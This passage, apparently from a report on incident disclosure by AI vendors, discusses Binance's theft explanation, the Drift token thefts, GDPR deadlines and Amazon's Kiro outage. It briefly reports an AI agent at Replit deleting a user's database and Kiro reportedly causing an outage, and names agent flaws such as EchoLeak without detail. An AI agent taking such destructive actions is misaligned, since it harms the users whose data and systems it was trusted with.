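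Binance's public explanation changed quickly. On the first day, it said it was looking into a "potential security issue" (Huamani, 2026, *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted*). Its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October attributed the theft to an engineer's compromised laptop and promised to cover all losses. The report four days later mentioned the AI tool. This is a counterexample to the idea that companies leave AI out of their explanations, but Binance could not have hidden the theft, and once the $6.3 billion loss was public, mentioning the tool probably did little further damage. Binance also had no obvious reason to protect the name of a tool meant for internal use.

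Customers withdrew $5.2 billion more than they deposited in the 46 hours after Binance reopened withdrawals (채, 2026, *바이낸스, 도난 토큰 98% 메웠지만…출금 재개 46시간 동안 52억 달러 순유출*). Most were presumably worried about their money rather than angry about an AI tool. We can't tell from the outflow whether a well-known vendor's name would have helped.

Segal also points out that an employee in the second engineer's position has a personal reason to stay quiet, because reporting the suspicious file means admitting to looking for another job on a company laptop. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance, but he advises companies to promise in advance not to punish employees who report such mistakes. His company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, though this advice costs nothing to follow.

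### What the vendor controls

A company that buys its agent may depend on the vendor to learn what happened in a breach. After the Drift thefts, Larsen and colleagues advised affected companies to open a support case with Salesforce to get the exact queries the attacker had run, so Salesforce had evidence that some of its customers lacked. Cloudflare was better prepared and could publish a list of the attacker's queries, with the time of each to the second.

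The vendor may also learn of a breach first. Salesloft revoked all the connections between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August and posted a notice on its website. Cloudflare had no indication that its own data was involved until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on 23 August, and it notified its customers on 2 September. The three-day delay gave the attacker no further access through Drift, but any passwords in the stolen text could still work until their owners changed them, and the owners didn't yet know they should. The Indian organisations in CERT-In's advisory depended even more on being told by the companies whose models had entered their systems, because none of the organisations had noticed anything.

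When a vendor is slow to report a breach, its customer's legal deadline also starts later. Under the GDPR, a company (the "controller") normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, counted from when its vendor (the "processor") tells it about the breach. The company has little chance of proving that the vendor waited too long when the only records are the vendor's.

Vendors can fix flaws in a cloud product without leaving a public record, since customers have nothing to install. The closest documented example is PipeLeak, a flaw for which Salesforce had issued no advisory, but outsiders had found it and made it public. There seems to be no documented case of a vendor secretly fixing an agent after customers had lost data, and such a case would only become known through a leak, a lawsuit or a later admission.

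Confidentiality terms could also keep a breach quiet. A vendor might give the insurer a report on the cause only if the insurer agrees not to share it. The insurer could still tell its customers that a thief has their records, because such terms usually allow disclosures that the law requires. But it might not be able to warn other companies about the weakness, because the law rarely requires such warnings. There seems to be no public case of a vendor using such a term to silence a customer about a breach through an agent. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that this doesn't happen, since a customer who keeps to the agreement won't talk about it.

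Sometimes the vendor doesn't know how a breach happened, or won't say. In early September, Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account or obtained the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. It had not responded to CyberScoop's questions since 26 August. Harrington thought the company was holding information back. Salesloft's investigators may still have been looking for the cause, but meanwhile its customers could not fully explain the breach to their own customers, even if they wanted to.

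### Vendors that use their own agents

When Amazon's engineers use Kiro, Amazon is both the deployer and the vendor. It has the logs and investigates incidents, but it also wants other companies to buy the product. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* notes that Amazon has reportedly encouraged employees to use Kiro instead of rival coding agents, and wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. An incident that made Kiro look unreliable could hurt its sales and its adoption within Amazon.

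Amazon's explanation, that an engineer's access controls were wrong, protected Kiro's reputation but did some damage to Amazon's own. Companies that trust AWS with their data might worry more about loose permissions there than about a coding agent they don't use, so the explanation was not simply the one that made Amazon look best. But nobody outside Amazon had the records to check it, and the competing account came from employees who spoke anonymously.

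An ordinary customer who has seen the damage can make an incident public even when the vendor has a product to defend. Jason Lemkin publicly described how Replit's agent had deleted his database, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. If a Replit employee had lost an internal database in the same way, Replit alone would have decided whether to tell anyone.

### What large vendors tell their customers

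Large vendors can also uncover breaches that nobody else would have noticed. Cloudflare began responding to the Drift thefts only when Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it. Google had never been a Drift customer, but it revoked the stolen Drift tokens that gave access to Workspace accounts and notified the administrators of the affected accounts. It also published the internet addresses the attacker had used so that other companies could search their logs. An insurer that had built its own agent would have had no vendor to warn it.

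Microsoft and Google also run bug bounties that cover their AI products, and security companies study popular products because a flaw in them attracts attention. Researchers found EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the two web form flaws in products from Microsoft and Salesforce. A small vendor's agent may have similar flaws that nobody has looked for. A buyer who compares vendors by the number of published flaws could therefore choose the one that nobody has tested. It would be more useful to ask how quickly each vendor fixed its flaws, whether it published an advisory, and whether it told the customers who might have lost data.

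A vendor's warning also makes a breach harder to hide, because the vendor knows which customers it notified and when, and a regulator can ask for that list. Companies that choose a large vendor to avoid blame may therefore have less control over whether a breach is disclosed.
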